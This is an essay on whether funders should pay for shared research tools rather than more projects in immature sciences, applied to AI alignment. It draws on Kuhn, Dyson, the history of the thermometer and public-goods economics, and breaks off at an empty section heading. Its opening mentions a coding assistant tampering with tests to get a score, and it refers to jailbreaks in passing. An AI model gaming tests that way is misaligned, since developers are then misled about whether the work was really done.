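# Building shared tools and infrastructure to speed up immature sciences, and what this implies for AI alignment

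## What the claim is, and the words it uses

A research tool is an instrument, dataset, material, software package or service that many researchers use to produce findings, such as a microscope or a public database of protein structures. A government or foundation that wants a science to move faster can pay for tools or pay more people to do more projects. The right balance may depend on the field. Researchers in a young science often don't know what a good project looks like, while those in a settled science such as chemistry mostly do. Some of the people who build and fund research think that tools should get a much larger share of the money in young sciences.

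AI alignment is a young science where the choice has become pressing. Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. One example is training a coding assistant to fix a faulty program rather than tamper with the tests to get the same score. Funding for this work is growing very fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. (AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, and includes alignment.) *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), an essay on the even larger sums that AI companies' founders and foundations have pledged, says nobody seems to have a concrete idea of how to spend so much productively.

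### The claim in its strongest form

The argument for tools starts from the immature field, one whose researchers do not yet agree on its central questions, methods or standards of success. The study of electricity was in this state in the early eighteenth century, when, as Kuhn wrote in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. Proponents think such a field lacks good ideas. If so, ideas are its bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits progress, and more of any other input adds little. Suppose each useful finding takes one good idea and one year of a researcher's time. A field with ten good ideas and ten researchers can produce ten findings in a year. If a donor pays for ninety more researchers, the field still produces ten useful findings, and the other ninety projects produce none, even if they looked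 worthwhile at the start.

Funding those ninety projects may do more harm than just wasting money. A commenter on *How to turn money into AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wrote that a large sum rewards whatever funders can recognize, so if they cannot say what good work is, applicants learn to look good to them. Another reader replied that scarce funding has the same effect, because every rejected applicant has a reason to imitate the projects that won.

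Paying for a tool avoids some of this. Its builders can often check whether it works (whether it resolves smaller objects, say, or reads more DNA per dollar) before anyone knows which theory is right. The tool also produces observations nobody was looking for. Marblestone and Gamick, in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, point to cheap DNA sequencing, which biologists now use in many ways its early engineers never anticipated. In the best case, a feedback loop begins in which the tool's observations suggest ideas, and those ideas lead scientists to use the tool more or build a better one. After Galileo's telescope showed moons circling Jupiter, astronomers wondered what else they were missing and built larger telescopes to find out.

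The last step explains why a donor or a state should pay. Many research tools are public goods, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using them. For example, any number of astronomers can copy a published star catalogue. Other tools need staff and upkeep. They become shared infrastructure when someone keeps them running for a whole field and opens them to people who did not build them, as CERN does with its particle accelerators. The Federation of American Scientists argues that universities and companies have little reason to supply such tools, because academic careers discourage large team projects that may end without a publication, and the profit motive rules out giving the product away. So the work goes undone, even where removing one bottleneck could start a chain of further research.

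The full claim is that when a field is short of ideas, funders who pay for more projects will run out of good ones, while paying for tools can produce the observations that ideas come from. The part about tools does not follow from the part about projects, because a field could be short of ideas and still get none from a new instrument, only more data that no one can interpret.

The first half is also open to doubt, at least for alignment. Mendel (2025) reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that the funder's technical safety team tripled its staff in a year and roughly tripled its grants, while impact per dollar stayed about the same. OpenAI's gift to a British government fund for alignment research let the fund support more proposals from a large pool that experts had already reviewed. Coefficient Giving also sees more promising projects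 than people to work on them. However, these funders are judging their own grants, and Mendel was recruiting colleagues at the time. In an immature field, promise is also the hardest quality to judge. This is decent evidence that fundable projects have not run out, but much weaker evidence that the additional projects yield new ideas.

People who know the field disagree about what it is short of. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* describes an earlier period when money was short and funders turned away applications that had passed their basic test of promise. lukeprog (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, now sees a shortage of people who can vet projects and recruit founders for new ones. Commenters disputed this. Marcus Abramovitch, for example, estimated that the field had roughly 28 full-time workers for every grantmaker, and thought a grantmaker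 should be able to handle more. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment needs ways to turn computing power into steady gains in honesty, monitoring and adherence to users' intent through many rounds of experiment, rather than one clever idea. If that is right, the case for buying tools should instead be that they speed up experiments people already know they should run.

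### Why people call alignment preparadigmatic

Alignment researchers usually call an immature field "preparadigmatic". The word comes from Kuhn's "paradigm", an achievement that the researchers in a field take as their common model. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation from a group that works on the theory of agents, applies it to alignment because the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. According to a comment under *How to turn money into AI safety*, researchers also do not know how best to frame the problem, what questions to ask or how to break it into parts, and each of these is a major open problem.

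The term "alignment" is ambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute, which backs an alignment fund of over £27 million, defines it as developing AI systems that operate according to our goals without unintended or harmful behaviour. This definition doesn't specify whose goals count, or which of their goals. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that the word can refer to different targets, and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) finds no agreed meaning for "value alignment".

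The best sign that the description fits comes from interpretability, research on what the internal computations of a neural network represent and do. A typical project traces which parts of a language model compute the sum when it adds two numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, shows that the methods have little in common. To explain the same behaviour, some researchers look for circuits made of whole modules of the network, others look for circuits of learned features, and others look for circuits of single neurons. They score their results on incompatible metrics and often report them for hand-picked examples. When two teams publish different explanations of the same behaviour, other researchers therefore have no standard way to tell which is better.

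Existing public tests count against the description. Anthropic points out that many alignment failures already have benchmarks, including MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A researcher with a new remedy for jailbreaks can run it on HarmBench and compare the score with everyone else's, as researchers do in a settled field. Anthropic contrasts these failures with problems that remain hard to judge, such as supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check, or getting a model to reveal what it knows. Dovetail also sees general agreement on a cluster of problems, but it says the concepts for solving them are still missing.

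So "preparadigmatic" seems true of some parts of alignment and out of date for others, and a tool that suits one part may be useless in another. The specialist journal that Riedel and MacKinlay are setting up, described in *An Alignment Journal*, is weak evidence that the field has matured further. They call "AI alignment" a contested label, and they are founding the journal partly because foundational work has no good place to go for review. Kuhn linked new journals to a field's first paradigm, but added that such trappings had since acquired a prestige of their own.

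### Three positions

Some people would build the tools first. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in a passage that Rickard reproduces, argued that a revolution driven by concepts explains old things in new ways, while one driven by tools discovers new things that have to be explained. If that is how sciences get their questions, it is a mistake to wait for good ideas before buying instruments. Pierre Baldi applies this idea to AI and calls for a publicly funded "telescope", the largest data and computing centre on Earth, where scientists could build the most powerful systems and study their safety. He puts the likely cost at over $100 billion. A more modest version of the argument is that even talented researchers need access to modern models to notice anything surprising in them. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* describes independent safety researchers whose resources largely confine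 them to models on the scale of GPT-2, which was released in 2019, while the big AI companies hold most of the infrastructure and share less and less of what they learn with it.

Others think that ideas and people come first and tools follow, since every instrument starts as somebody's idea. The Leyden jar, an early device for storing electric charge, came from experimenters who already thought of electricity as a fluid and tried to bottle it. In alignment, the shortages that people report are often of researchers or their time. Anthropic finds that even on failures with good benchmarks, progress is limited by the time researchers need to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix holds up elsewhere. *How to turn money into AI safety* proposes spending on courses, paid training places and more research groups. One of its readers would rather have many people work in different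 directions without a standard curriculum, which would fix everybody on a single way of seeing the problem. A standard tool could plausibly do the same. Resolution, a new alignment non-profit to which Coefficient Giving has granted $160 million, is investing heavily in automating research, which is a kind of tool, but its founders expect theory to make more of that automation possible, since principled approaches give better filters for choosing directions.

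A third group would wait to build shared tools until a field agrees on what to measure. Fisher, in *Kuhn and Measurement*, reports Kuhn's observation that scientists often cannot get numbers that compare well with a theory until they know which numbers to look for. On this view, if a tool is built too early, each school will interpret its readings in its own favour. Interpretability seems to be an example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes judging all methods on the same five qualities, including whether an explanation is complete, stable and identifies real causes. It presents this kind of shared evaluation as necessary for turning a collection of promising techniques into a cumulative science. The difficulty with waiting for agreement is that a benchmark is itself a research tool, and if enough people adopt it, their agreement on what to measure may be a result of the tool rather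 than a precondition for it.

### What evidence could settle it

The three positions imply different results when researchers in an unsettled field get a new tool. If tools generate ideas, those researchers should start asking new questions. If progress is limited by a shortage of people and ideas, researchers should mostly do their existing work faster. If agreement on measurement has to come first, the tool should help only where a common test already exists. Philosophers and economists can explain why each outcome is possible, but they need evidence to know how often each one occurs.

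Case histories are the only evidence that shows the whole path from instrument to idea. But people choose them by their outcome. The telescope and the Human Genome Project are well known because they worked, while historians rarely write about a database that its intended users ignored, so failures have to be included deliberately. Counts of discoveries include more cases, but someone must first decide what qualifies as a discovery and whether to credit the instrument or its user.

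Natural experiments are better at identifying cause and effect. They use an event outside researchers' control, such as a change in the price of access, that gave some researchers a tool but not others. The comparison is fair, but the economists who run it can usually observe only papers and citations, which measure volume more than insight. A tool that let a field publish twice as many papers on its old questions would score very well on these measures. Laboratory experiments can get closer to the quality of people's choices, but their tasks are simple, last an hour or so, and have an answer the experimenter already knows.

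Founders often write the accounts of organizations that exist to build tools. Marblestone and Gamick started Convergent Research, which launches focused research organizations (time-limited non-profits with a full-time team that builds one tool or dataset for a field). After four years, they report being "more convinced than ever" that a directed approach works. Founders have the best view of what went wrong, and these two admit that the fixed milestones they first set years in advance worked badly for their teams. But they cannot show what the same money would have done elsewhere.

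## Kuhn, Galison and Dyson on whether tools or ideas come first

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, gave the best-known reasons for doubting that new instruments can rescue a young science. He made one argument, about collecting facts, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) and another, about measurement, in a 1961 paper. Together they are probably the strongest case against building tools early.

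### Kuhn on collecting facts

Kuhn argued that before a field has a paradigm, every fact that might bear on the subject looks equally relevant. Researchers therefore choose facts almost at random and, with no reason to seek information that is hard to get, mostly record what is close to hand. Kuhn called the result a morass and pointed to the "natural histories" compiled in the seventeenth century in the style of Francis Bacon. The history of heat lists the warming that occurs when substances mix, which later proved revealing, next to the warmth of dung heaps, which was too complicated for any theory of the time.

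Compilers also left out important details. If you rub a glass rod and hold it near chaff, the chaff jumps to the rod and then bounces off. The bounce is electrical repulsion, but almost none of the early histories of electricity mention it, because it looked like a mechanical rebound. A modern database can fail in the same way, because its designers choose what to record, and nobody can later look up what they left out.

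In Kuhn's account, a field usually gets past its early confusion when one school's beliefs lead it to concentrate on a small part of the evidence that happens to be revealing. His main example is the Leyden jar, which was invented by electricians who thought electricity was a fluid. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar, and his success was the best argument for the theory that became the field's first paradigm. Electricians as a group did not design much special equipment until after that. They found few new kinds of electrical phenomena in the half-century after 1740, but by the end of that period writing on electricity was very different even from Franklin's.

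But the jar was a tool, and it existed before electricians agreed on anything. Its makers had only a crude idea that many of their colleagues rejected. So Kuhn's example shows a device coming before agreement, though not before ideas. He also accepted that technology had often been vital to new sciences, because crafts such as metallurgy and medicine turn up facts that casual observation would miss.

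### Kuhn on measurement

The central claim of Kuhn's 1961 paper, "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science", is that the road from scientific law to measurement "can rarely be traveled in the reverse direction" (quoted in Andrich, 1998, *Theory precedes measurement*).

Raw measurements are full of errors, and a scientist needs some idea of the right answer to know which errors to look for. In *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, Bokulich and Bocchi give Kuhn's example of a pendulum. Newton's theory describes an ideal pendulum, but a real one hangs from a string that has weight and stretches, and the air slows it down. Physicists who trusted the theory spent generations working out how much to allow for each of these effects. Without the theory, they could not have known that air drag was an error to subtract rather than part of the law they were looking for.

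Chemistry is a harder case for the view that data should come first. John Dalton proposed in the early nineteenth century that elements combine atom by atom, so the weights in related compounds should form simple ratios. The existing data did not show this clearly. Joseph Proust, a careful chemist, had measured the oxygen in the two oxides of copper at a ratio of 1.47 to 1, where Dalton's theory required 2 to 1. Once chemists knew what to look for, they adjusted their instruments and techniques until they measured the ratios Dalton predicted. Bloor (2016) reports in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* that Kuhn compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy and meant it as praise. The approach worked because Dalton was broadly right, and chemists who adjusted their instruments to fit a wrong theory could have spent years on it.

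Kuhn thought that measurement leads to discoveries, but mainly in mature sciences. Astronomers found Neptune because Uranus strayed slightly from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. If the theory had been vague, they would have had no reason to find the orbit odd.

As Bloor points out, Kuhn held that theory has to come before measurement, not before experiment in general. People who quote Kuhn's argument against tools tend to miss this limit. Someone who sees bacteria through a microscope for the first time doesn't need to know what numbers to expect. So Kuhn's two arguments are good reasons to distrust a giant dataset with no question behind it, or a score for a quality that nobody can define, but much weaker reasons to distrust an instrument that lets people see or do something new.

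### Galison and Dyson on instruments

Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) divides the history of particle physics instruments into two traditions. In the image tradition, physicists used cloud chambers, photographic emulsions and bubble chambers to make pictures of particle tracks. One good picture could establish a new particle, as Carl Anderson's photograph of the positron did in 1932. In the logic tradition, they used Geiger counters and later spark chambers to count large numbers of events, and argued from statistics. People trained on one instrument tended to move to the next in the same tradition, and took their skills and their idea of what counts as proof with them.

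These traditions carried on through major changes in theory. In Kuhn's account, a revolution replaces a field's theories, methods and standards more or less together. Galison thinks that abrupt changes in theory, experiment and instruments usually come at different times, so physicists who have just given up a theory still have working machines and know how to use them. A machine can also be useful beyond its original purpose. Charles Wilson started building cloud chambers in the 1890s to imitate clouds, and only later used them to photograph the tracks of charged particles.

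In *Practice All the Way Down*, Galison also offers an explanation of why Kuhn saw science "from theory down, not observation up". Kuhn spent part of the Second World War calculating how much power it would take to jam enemy radar, while other people took the measurements. His doctoral work improved a method of approximation for metals, and changed one calculated value for lithium from 0.700 to 0.706. None of this work involved a new instrument. That may well be why Kuhn paid so little attention to tools, but it doesn't show that his view was wrong. Galison's own evidence comes from one of the most mature sciences, so it is weak evidence about fields whose researchers have never agreed on fundamentals.

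In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), Dyson complained that Kuhn had misled a generation into thinking that concepts drive all scientific revolutions. He counted seven major revolutions driven by concepts in the last 500 years: those of Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein, and quantum mechanics. He counted about twenty driven by tools. His two prime examples were Galileo's use of the telescope and the use of X-ray diffraction to find the structure of DNA.

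Like any count of discoveries, this one depends on judgement calls. But even if Dyson counted correctly, he did not answer what Kuhn said about young sciences.

 

Kuhn set aside astronomy, whose first paradigm he dated to prehistory, and fields like biochemistry, which formed from already mature specialties. Both of Dyson's prime examples come from these kinds of fields.

But the DNA case suggests a way around Kuhn. Jogalekar (2010), in *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease*, describes how William and Lawrence Bragg learned to locate the atoms in a crystal from the angles at which it scatters X-rays. John Randall, a physicist who had worked on radar, later moved into biology and brought Maurice Wilkins and Rosalind Franklin to King's College London, where they took X-ray pictures of DNA. They could trust these pictures without a theory of heredity because physicists already had a theory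 of X-rays. A young field can therefore borrow an instrument from an older field that understands how it works.

Dyson returned to the subject in a short essay for *Science*, *Is science mostly driven by ideas or by tools?* (2012). By then, according to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, he was arguing that revolutions driven by ideas and by tools alternate and build on each other. The article adds that tools may matter most where the subject is too complicated for theory. Chemists, for example, still find it far easier to crystallize a molecule and look at its structure than to predict the structure from quantum mechanics. The article also describes neuroscience and genomics as fields with an enormous number of facts and no general theory. That could mean a theory is coming, but it is also what Kuhn would have expected.

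### The thermometer

The history of the thermometer is a more direct test, because Kuhn listed the study of heat as a science that had no paradigm before Joseph Black's work in the mid-eighteenth century. By then people had been improving thermometers for about 150 years. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Temperature measurement starts with touch, which can rank things as hotter or colder but is sometimes wrong. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The first improvement was the thermoscope, a tube in which air or liquid expands as it warms. It has no numbers, but it gives a single reading for the lukewarm water. People could trust it because it matched touch in most cases, and they could then use it to overrule touch in the others.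 NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on Chang's book, quotes his rule that a new standard should respect the old one as far as is plausible but may contradict it.

To put a numbered scale on a thermometer, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked thermometers to his own standard. People had proposed as fixed points the first night frost, melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water a hand could bear. A thermoscope, which has no numbered scale, can still rule out a bad candidate by showing that the liquid stands at a different height each time. By 1741 Anders Celsius was using melting ice and boiling water.

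The boiling point of water also turned out to vary. It depends on air pressure, so a Royal Society committee formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air was a more serious problem. After he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the air, the water did not boil until 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac later found that ordinary water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Henry Cavendish's remedy, holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water, worked well. In 1842 François Marcet found that even when water was boiling at over 105°C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

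Researchers were still arguing about what makes water boil decades after they had adopted the steam point. Around 1880 John Aitken showed that the temperature at which steam condenses isn't fixed either, because in dust-free air steam can cool below the usual temperature without condensing. The steam point had seemed reliable only because ordinary air is dusty. Chang acknowledges how much luck this involved.

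Makers also had to decide how to divide the scale between the fixed points. If they marked 0 and 100 on thermometers filled with different liquids and spaced the degrees evenly, the alcohol thermometer would read 44 and the water one 26 when the mercury one read 50. To find out which was right, they would already have to know the real temperature. De Luc tried to get around this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the resulting temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, according to NYU's figures. Mercury seemed the most accurate, but De Luc had assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. Dalton's theory of heat implied that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied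 that they were lower.

Henri Victor Regnault got past this in the 1840s by setting aside theories of heat and testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers failed because different kinds of glass expand differently. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5°C and one made with another read 354.0°C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other up to 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures. His apparatus still relied on mercury thermometers for one correction, but it was too small for their errors to matter much.

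A year after Regnault published these results, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. Thermometers had changed the theory of heat long before that. Around 1760 Black used them to show that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting warmer, so heat and temperature must be different. This was the kind of feedback loop that proponents of tools hope for, and it started before the field had a paradigm.

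Chang calls the process epistemic iteration. An inquiry starts from an imperfect position and uses its own results to correct that position, according to the HPS Podcast, which interviewed him about it.

### How much the thermometer proves

The thermometer is an exception to Kuhn's rule because people built it, and improved it a great deal, before they agreed on a theory of what it measures. But theory may still have played a part. An encyclopedia article, *Measurement and Measurement Theory*, notes that Fahrenheit made mercury thermometers long before physicists established the conservation of energy, but that precise calibration relies on theories of heat. Even Regnault had to assume that an object has only one temperature at a time.

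Instruments that pass Regnault's test by agreeing with one another may still all be wrong in the same way, a weakness that matters for other fields too. And if two types of thermometer had each passed but disagreed with each other, he would have had no way to choose between them.

Almost 250 years passed between the first thermoscopes and Regnault's tables. A well-funded team could surely go faster, but a donor who cites this history should expect many rounds of correction rather than one successful instrument.

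Above all, thermometer makers could start from the everyday sense of hot and cold. A historical article excerpted by the blogger skybrian disputes Chang's suggestion that people were once unsure what thermometers measured. According to the article, people readily said it was temperature, even if they understood temperature poorly. If this is right, thermometer makers had an even firmer starting point than Chang implies, and their case is a less useful guide to fields without one.

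### Fields without a sense of hot and cold

Callahan (2016), in *Measurement is not the way to make a science quantitative*, uses Kuhn's argument against social scientists who measure happiness by asking people to rate their own from 1 to 10. Callahan objects that these scientists have no theory of what they are measuring. The makers of thermoscopes had no accepted theory either, but they could check their instruments against people's judgements, because people mostly agree about which of two bowls of water is hotter. A column of liquid rises and falls in line with those judgements and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, whereas nothing tracks happiness nearly so well.

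People have a rough sense of this kind for alignment problems such as jailbreaks, since most can tell whether a chatbot has given instructions for making a weapon. But when a model's work is too hard for people to check, a new measure of its honesty would have no rough standard to improve on.

In interpretability, the nearest equivalent to judging temperature by touch is a researcher's feeling that an explanation looks right. This is a poor guide, because a convincing label for a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activity can still be wrong. Intervention is a better starting point. If researchers think that one part of a network stores a certain fact, they can alter that part and see whether the model's answers change. They can also make their own fixed point by training a model to have a known flaw and checking whether a tool finds it. But a planted flaw may be easier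 to find than one that arises by itself, so a tool could pass this test and still fail on ordinary models. Boiling water had a similar problem as a fixed point for thermometers, since De Luc's purified water and the water in a kitchen kettle boiled at temperatures 12 degrees apart.

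## The economics of shared tools: why they are undersupplied and when they start a feedback loop

A thermometer maker could charge every customer, but Regnault's tables were harder to charge for because any physicist could copy them once he had published them. Many research tools are like the tables, expensive to produce but almost free to share. Economists' standard explanation for why too few of them get made is that producers can't charge everyone who benefits.

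### Why researchers build too little

*Internalizing Externalities* (Hill, Stein and Williams, 2020) describes how Williams and a co-author spent nearly ten years on a paper about patents on human genes, much of it getting the US patent office's records into a usable form. They prepared only the 1,500 or so applications the paper needed. A little more work would have covered every application, and other researchers often ask for their estimates of how readily each examiner grants patents, but the extra work would have helped only other people's papers. Some scientists go further and hold back data to stay ahead of competitors.

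*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) expresses this problem as a formula for AI benchmarks. Suppose the producer of a benchmark captures only a share α of its total value. Society does best if the producer keeps improving the benchmark until another dollar of spending adds only a dollar of value. The producer stops earlier, when its own share of the added value (α times the total) falls to a dollar. If α is one tenth, the producer stops when another dollar would still add ten dollars of value. The same reasoning applies to any tool, though α is hard to measure.

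Academics are rewarded mainly for publications, and a tool earns most of its credit when the paper announcing it comes out. Fixing bugs after that does little for the author's career, and someone who takes over the work later may get no citations. *An Intelligent Infrastructure as a Foundation for Modern Science* (2025) describes how neuroscience tools fall into disrepair as a result and findings become harder to reproduce. Companies also benefit from this unpaid work. According to *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025), they use free software for the statistical language R that academics help maintain with no guarantee of even an acknowledgement. People who study science mostly count papers and citations, as *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) points out, so a program that thousands of researchers rely on may hardly show up in their data.

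Checking a tool brings even less credit than building one. Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, describe how biologists who got cell samples from one another's laboratories sometimes received the wrong cells. In the 1970s Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators found that dozens of widely used cell lines contained cervical cancer cells from a single patient, Henrietta Lacks. A biologist who thought she was experimenting on healthy lung cells might have been experimenting on tumour cells. All biologists would have gained from reliable samples, but none gained much by testing everyone else's. Furman and Stern cite a 1999 estimate that more than a fifth of cell lines might still have the wrong label.

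### Why firms do not fill the gap

A firm can sell a tool only if it can keep out people who don't pay. *The Economics of Maps* (Nagaraj and Stern, 2020) explains why mapmakers find this difficult. Copyright protects how a map presents facts but not the facts themselves, so a rival can reuse them without paying for a survey. Some mapmakers add invented towns to their maps to catch copiers.

When a firm can control access, it has to charge far more than the cost of making a copy. Copying a satellite image costs almost nothing, but the firm has to recover the cost of the satellite, so some people who would have made good use of the image go without. Firms also cover cities more thoroughly than the countryside, where there is less demand.

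The Landsat satellite programme shows how much restricted access can cost researchers. In 1985 the US government transferred the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculate that a typical study of how three places changed needed at least six images, which cost $26,400. After the government took the programme back in 1995, the same images cost $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them, and research using Landsat increased.

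High prices probably do the most harm in immature fields. A mining company can estimate what an image is worth to it, but a scientist who doesn't yet know what to look for will struggle to justify buying one. According to the National Academies' *The Role of Scientific and Technical Data and Information* (2003), high charges are particularly damaging to exploratory research.

Firms also tend to stock what they already know will sell. Furman and Stern report that commercial suppliers of biological materials concentrate on a narrow range with high margins and low storage costs. In the late 1960s Thomas Brock discovered a microbe in the hot springs of Yellowstone that could survive rapid heating and cooling. Nobody had a practical use for it, but the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit, kept samples of such organisms. More than 15 years later, researchers at the company Cetus found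 a material in that collection that could withstand the extreme temperature changes in PCR, a method of copying DNA that went on to transform biology. People tell this story because it turned out well, and it doesn't show that storing everything else was worth the money.

Selling data to scientists the way chemicals or computers are sold, a comparison that the National Research Council's *Bits of Power* (1997) considers, works badly because almost any price turns away someone who could have used the data at no cost to anyone else. Charging does work for a microscope, since each one costs money to make and the buyer can pay for it. So the public-goods argument is strongest for data, software and standards. Very large instruments need a different argument, since their owners can turn people away and machine time is limited. Republic of Science's *Science Infrastructure in the Age of AI* argues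 that the upfront cost is too high for a single university or company that would use the machine only part of the time.

### Who pays for upkeep

Free tools still cost money to run. FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genetics, depends on curators who read new papers and enter the findings. Its team in Cambridge lost the US government money that paid for most of this work, and FlyBase now asks laboratories to give $250 a year for each fly researcher. If too few contribute, the database will no longer be updated and will become less useful every year. Every fly laboratory would be worse off, but each can keep using FlyBase without paying and hope the others pay.

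Governments can solve this problem, but often for only a few years at a time. In October 2026 the European Commission announced €57 million for three biology resources, including €30 million for the protein database UniProt (Allueva y Álava, 2026, *European Commission grants €57 million to critical open data resources*). Some of these resources had relied on fragmented, short-term funding (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU invests €65m to bolster key biotech data amid funding vulnerabilities*). Focused research organizations are temporary too, so somebody else has to maintain their tools afterwards.

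### A small model of ideas and experiments

The public-goods argument explains why a useful tool might not get built. A funder also needs to know whether a particular tool would give an immature field new ideas. A small model can show what that depends on, using numbers chosen only for illustration:

Ideas next year = (1 − d) × ideas now + a × experiments

Experiments = the smaller of (budget ÷ cost per experiment) and (b × ideas now)

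An idea here is a question good enough to justify some experiments. Each year, a share d of ideas goes stale because someone has settled them or they have led nowhere. The number of new ideas an average experiment produces is a, and the number of experiments each idea supports in a year is b.

Take a field with 100 ideas and a budget of $1 million a year, where d = 0.1, b = 4 and a = 0.02.

| Cost per experiment | Experiments the budget allows | Experiments the ideas support | Experiments run | Ideas next year |
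|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 92 |
| $5,000 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 94 |
| $2,500 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 98 |
| $1,250 | 800 | 400 | 400 | 98 |

At $10,000 per experiment, the budget runs out before the ideas do, so halving the cost doubles the number of experiments. At $2,500, the researchers are already running every experiment their ideas support, so another price cut would not lead to more experiments.

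Even then, the field ends the year with fewer ideas than it had at the start. Each idea leads to four experiments, which together produce 0.08 new ideas, while 0.1 of an idea goes stale. When ideas are the limit, the stock of ideas is multiplied each year by 1 − d + (a × b), so it grows only if a × b is greater than d. Here the multiplier is 0.98, so the field would shrink however large its budget was.

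Now suppose researchers get an instrument that shows them things they didn't expect, and a rises to 0.04. The factor becomes 1.06 and the feedback loop starts. If experiments cost $1,000 each, the stock of ideas grows by 6% a year for about 16 years, from 100 to 250. By then the field has enough ideas for 1,000 experiments a year, which is all it can afford. Growth slows, and the stock levels off near 400, where the 40 new ideas each year only replace the 40 that go stale. Cheaper experiments then become valuable again, and halving their cost would raise that level to 800.

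So where ideas are scarce, a tool has to do more than make existing work faster or less expensive. It has to show researchers something new, which raises a, or let them run experiments they could not run before, which raises b. Suppose a software package lets interpretability researchers finish in an hour an analysis that used to take a day. They will answer more questions if they have plenty of good ones, but otherwise they will only save time. Researchers who lack good questions would benefit more from a method that lets them test previously untestable claims about a network, even if it were slow and expensive.

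Preserving old materials can also help, by lowering d. The Yellowstone microbe, for instance, was still available when someone had a use for it. In the example, cutting d from 0.1 to 0.06 would make the field grow by 2% a year without any new instrument.

### Where the model could mislead

Price and novelty are harder to separate in practice than in the model, because a lower price can make new kinds of experiments possible. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied American academics who shared supercomputers with too little time for everyone. A 10% larger allocation led to 15% more papers, and researchers moved towards newer and less popular topics. Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, found that easier access to genetically engineered mice also led to more varied research. A funder considering a cheaper tool should therefore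 ask what people would do with it that they can't do now.

The model also assumes that thinking and experimenting can't replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined a similar assumption by looking at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when neither input can replace the other and high when they are easy to swap. Their first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that they are easy to swap. When they allowed for experiments needing more computing power as the leading AI models get larger, the estimate fell to about zero, as the model here assumes. They had only 27 data points and had to guess how much computing went to research, so I would not put much weight on either estimate. If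 the first is closer to the truth, cheap experiments would help somewhat even in a field short of ideas, because researchers could try things out instead of reasoning about them.

Good ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady. In the example above, the growing field would start to shrink again if a fell from 0.04 to below 0.025. The paper models a similar loop in which AI systems help to improve AI. It multiplies the strengths of the links, much as a × b does here, so one weak link can hold back the whole process.

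AI could have the opposite effect. Republic of Science expects language models to make hypotheses so easy to produce that science will mainly be short of the capacity to test them. The budget would then limit progress, and the right investment would be in making experiments cheaper. This seems plausible for fields like particle physics, which already have more hypotheses than they can test. In an immature field, however, a model could produce a thousand hypotheses that nobody knows how to test, and none of them would count as an idea in the sense used here.

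The model also leaves out delay. If a new instrument takes ten years to change what researchers think about, the example field loses about 18 of its 100 ideas before the recovery begins. Upkeep can cancel out a tool's savings. Suppose a facility halves the cost of an experiment from $10,000 to $5,000 but takes $500,000 a year from the same $1 million budget. The field can then afford 100 experiments, the same number as before. The model also treats every experiment as equally likely to produce a new idea, but a popular tool could draw everyone to the same few questions, so that *a* falls as more people use it.

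## Telescopes, and counts of discoveries by instrument

A field short of ideas needs surprising discoveries, and astronomy is a good field for checking how often new instruments lead to them. A telescope that detects a new kind of signal may reveal a new kind of object, and historians can date both the instrument and the discovery. The astronomer Martin Harwit did this for the whole history of astronomy in *Cosmic Discovery* (1981).

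### Harwit's 43 phenomena

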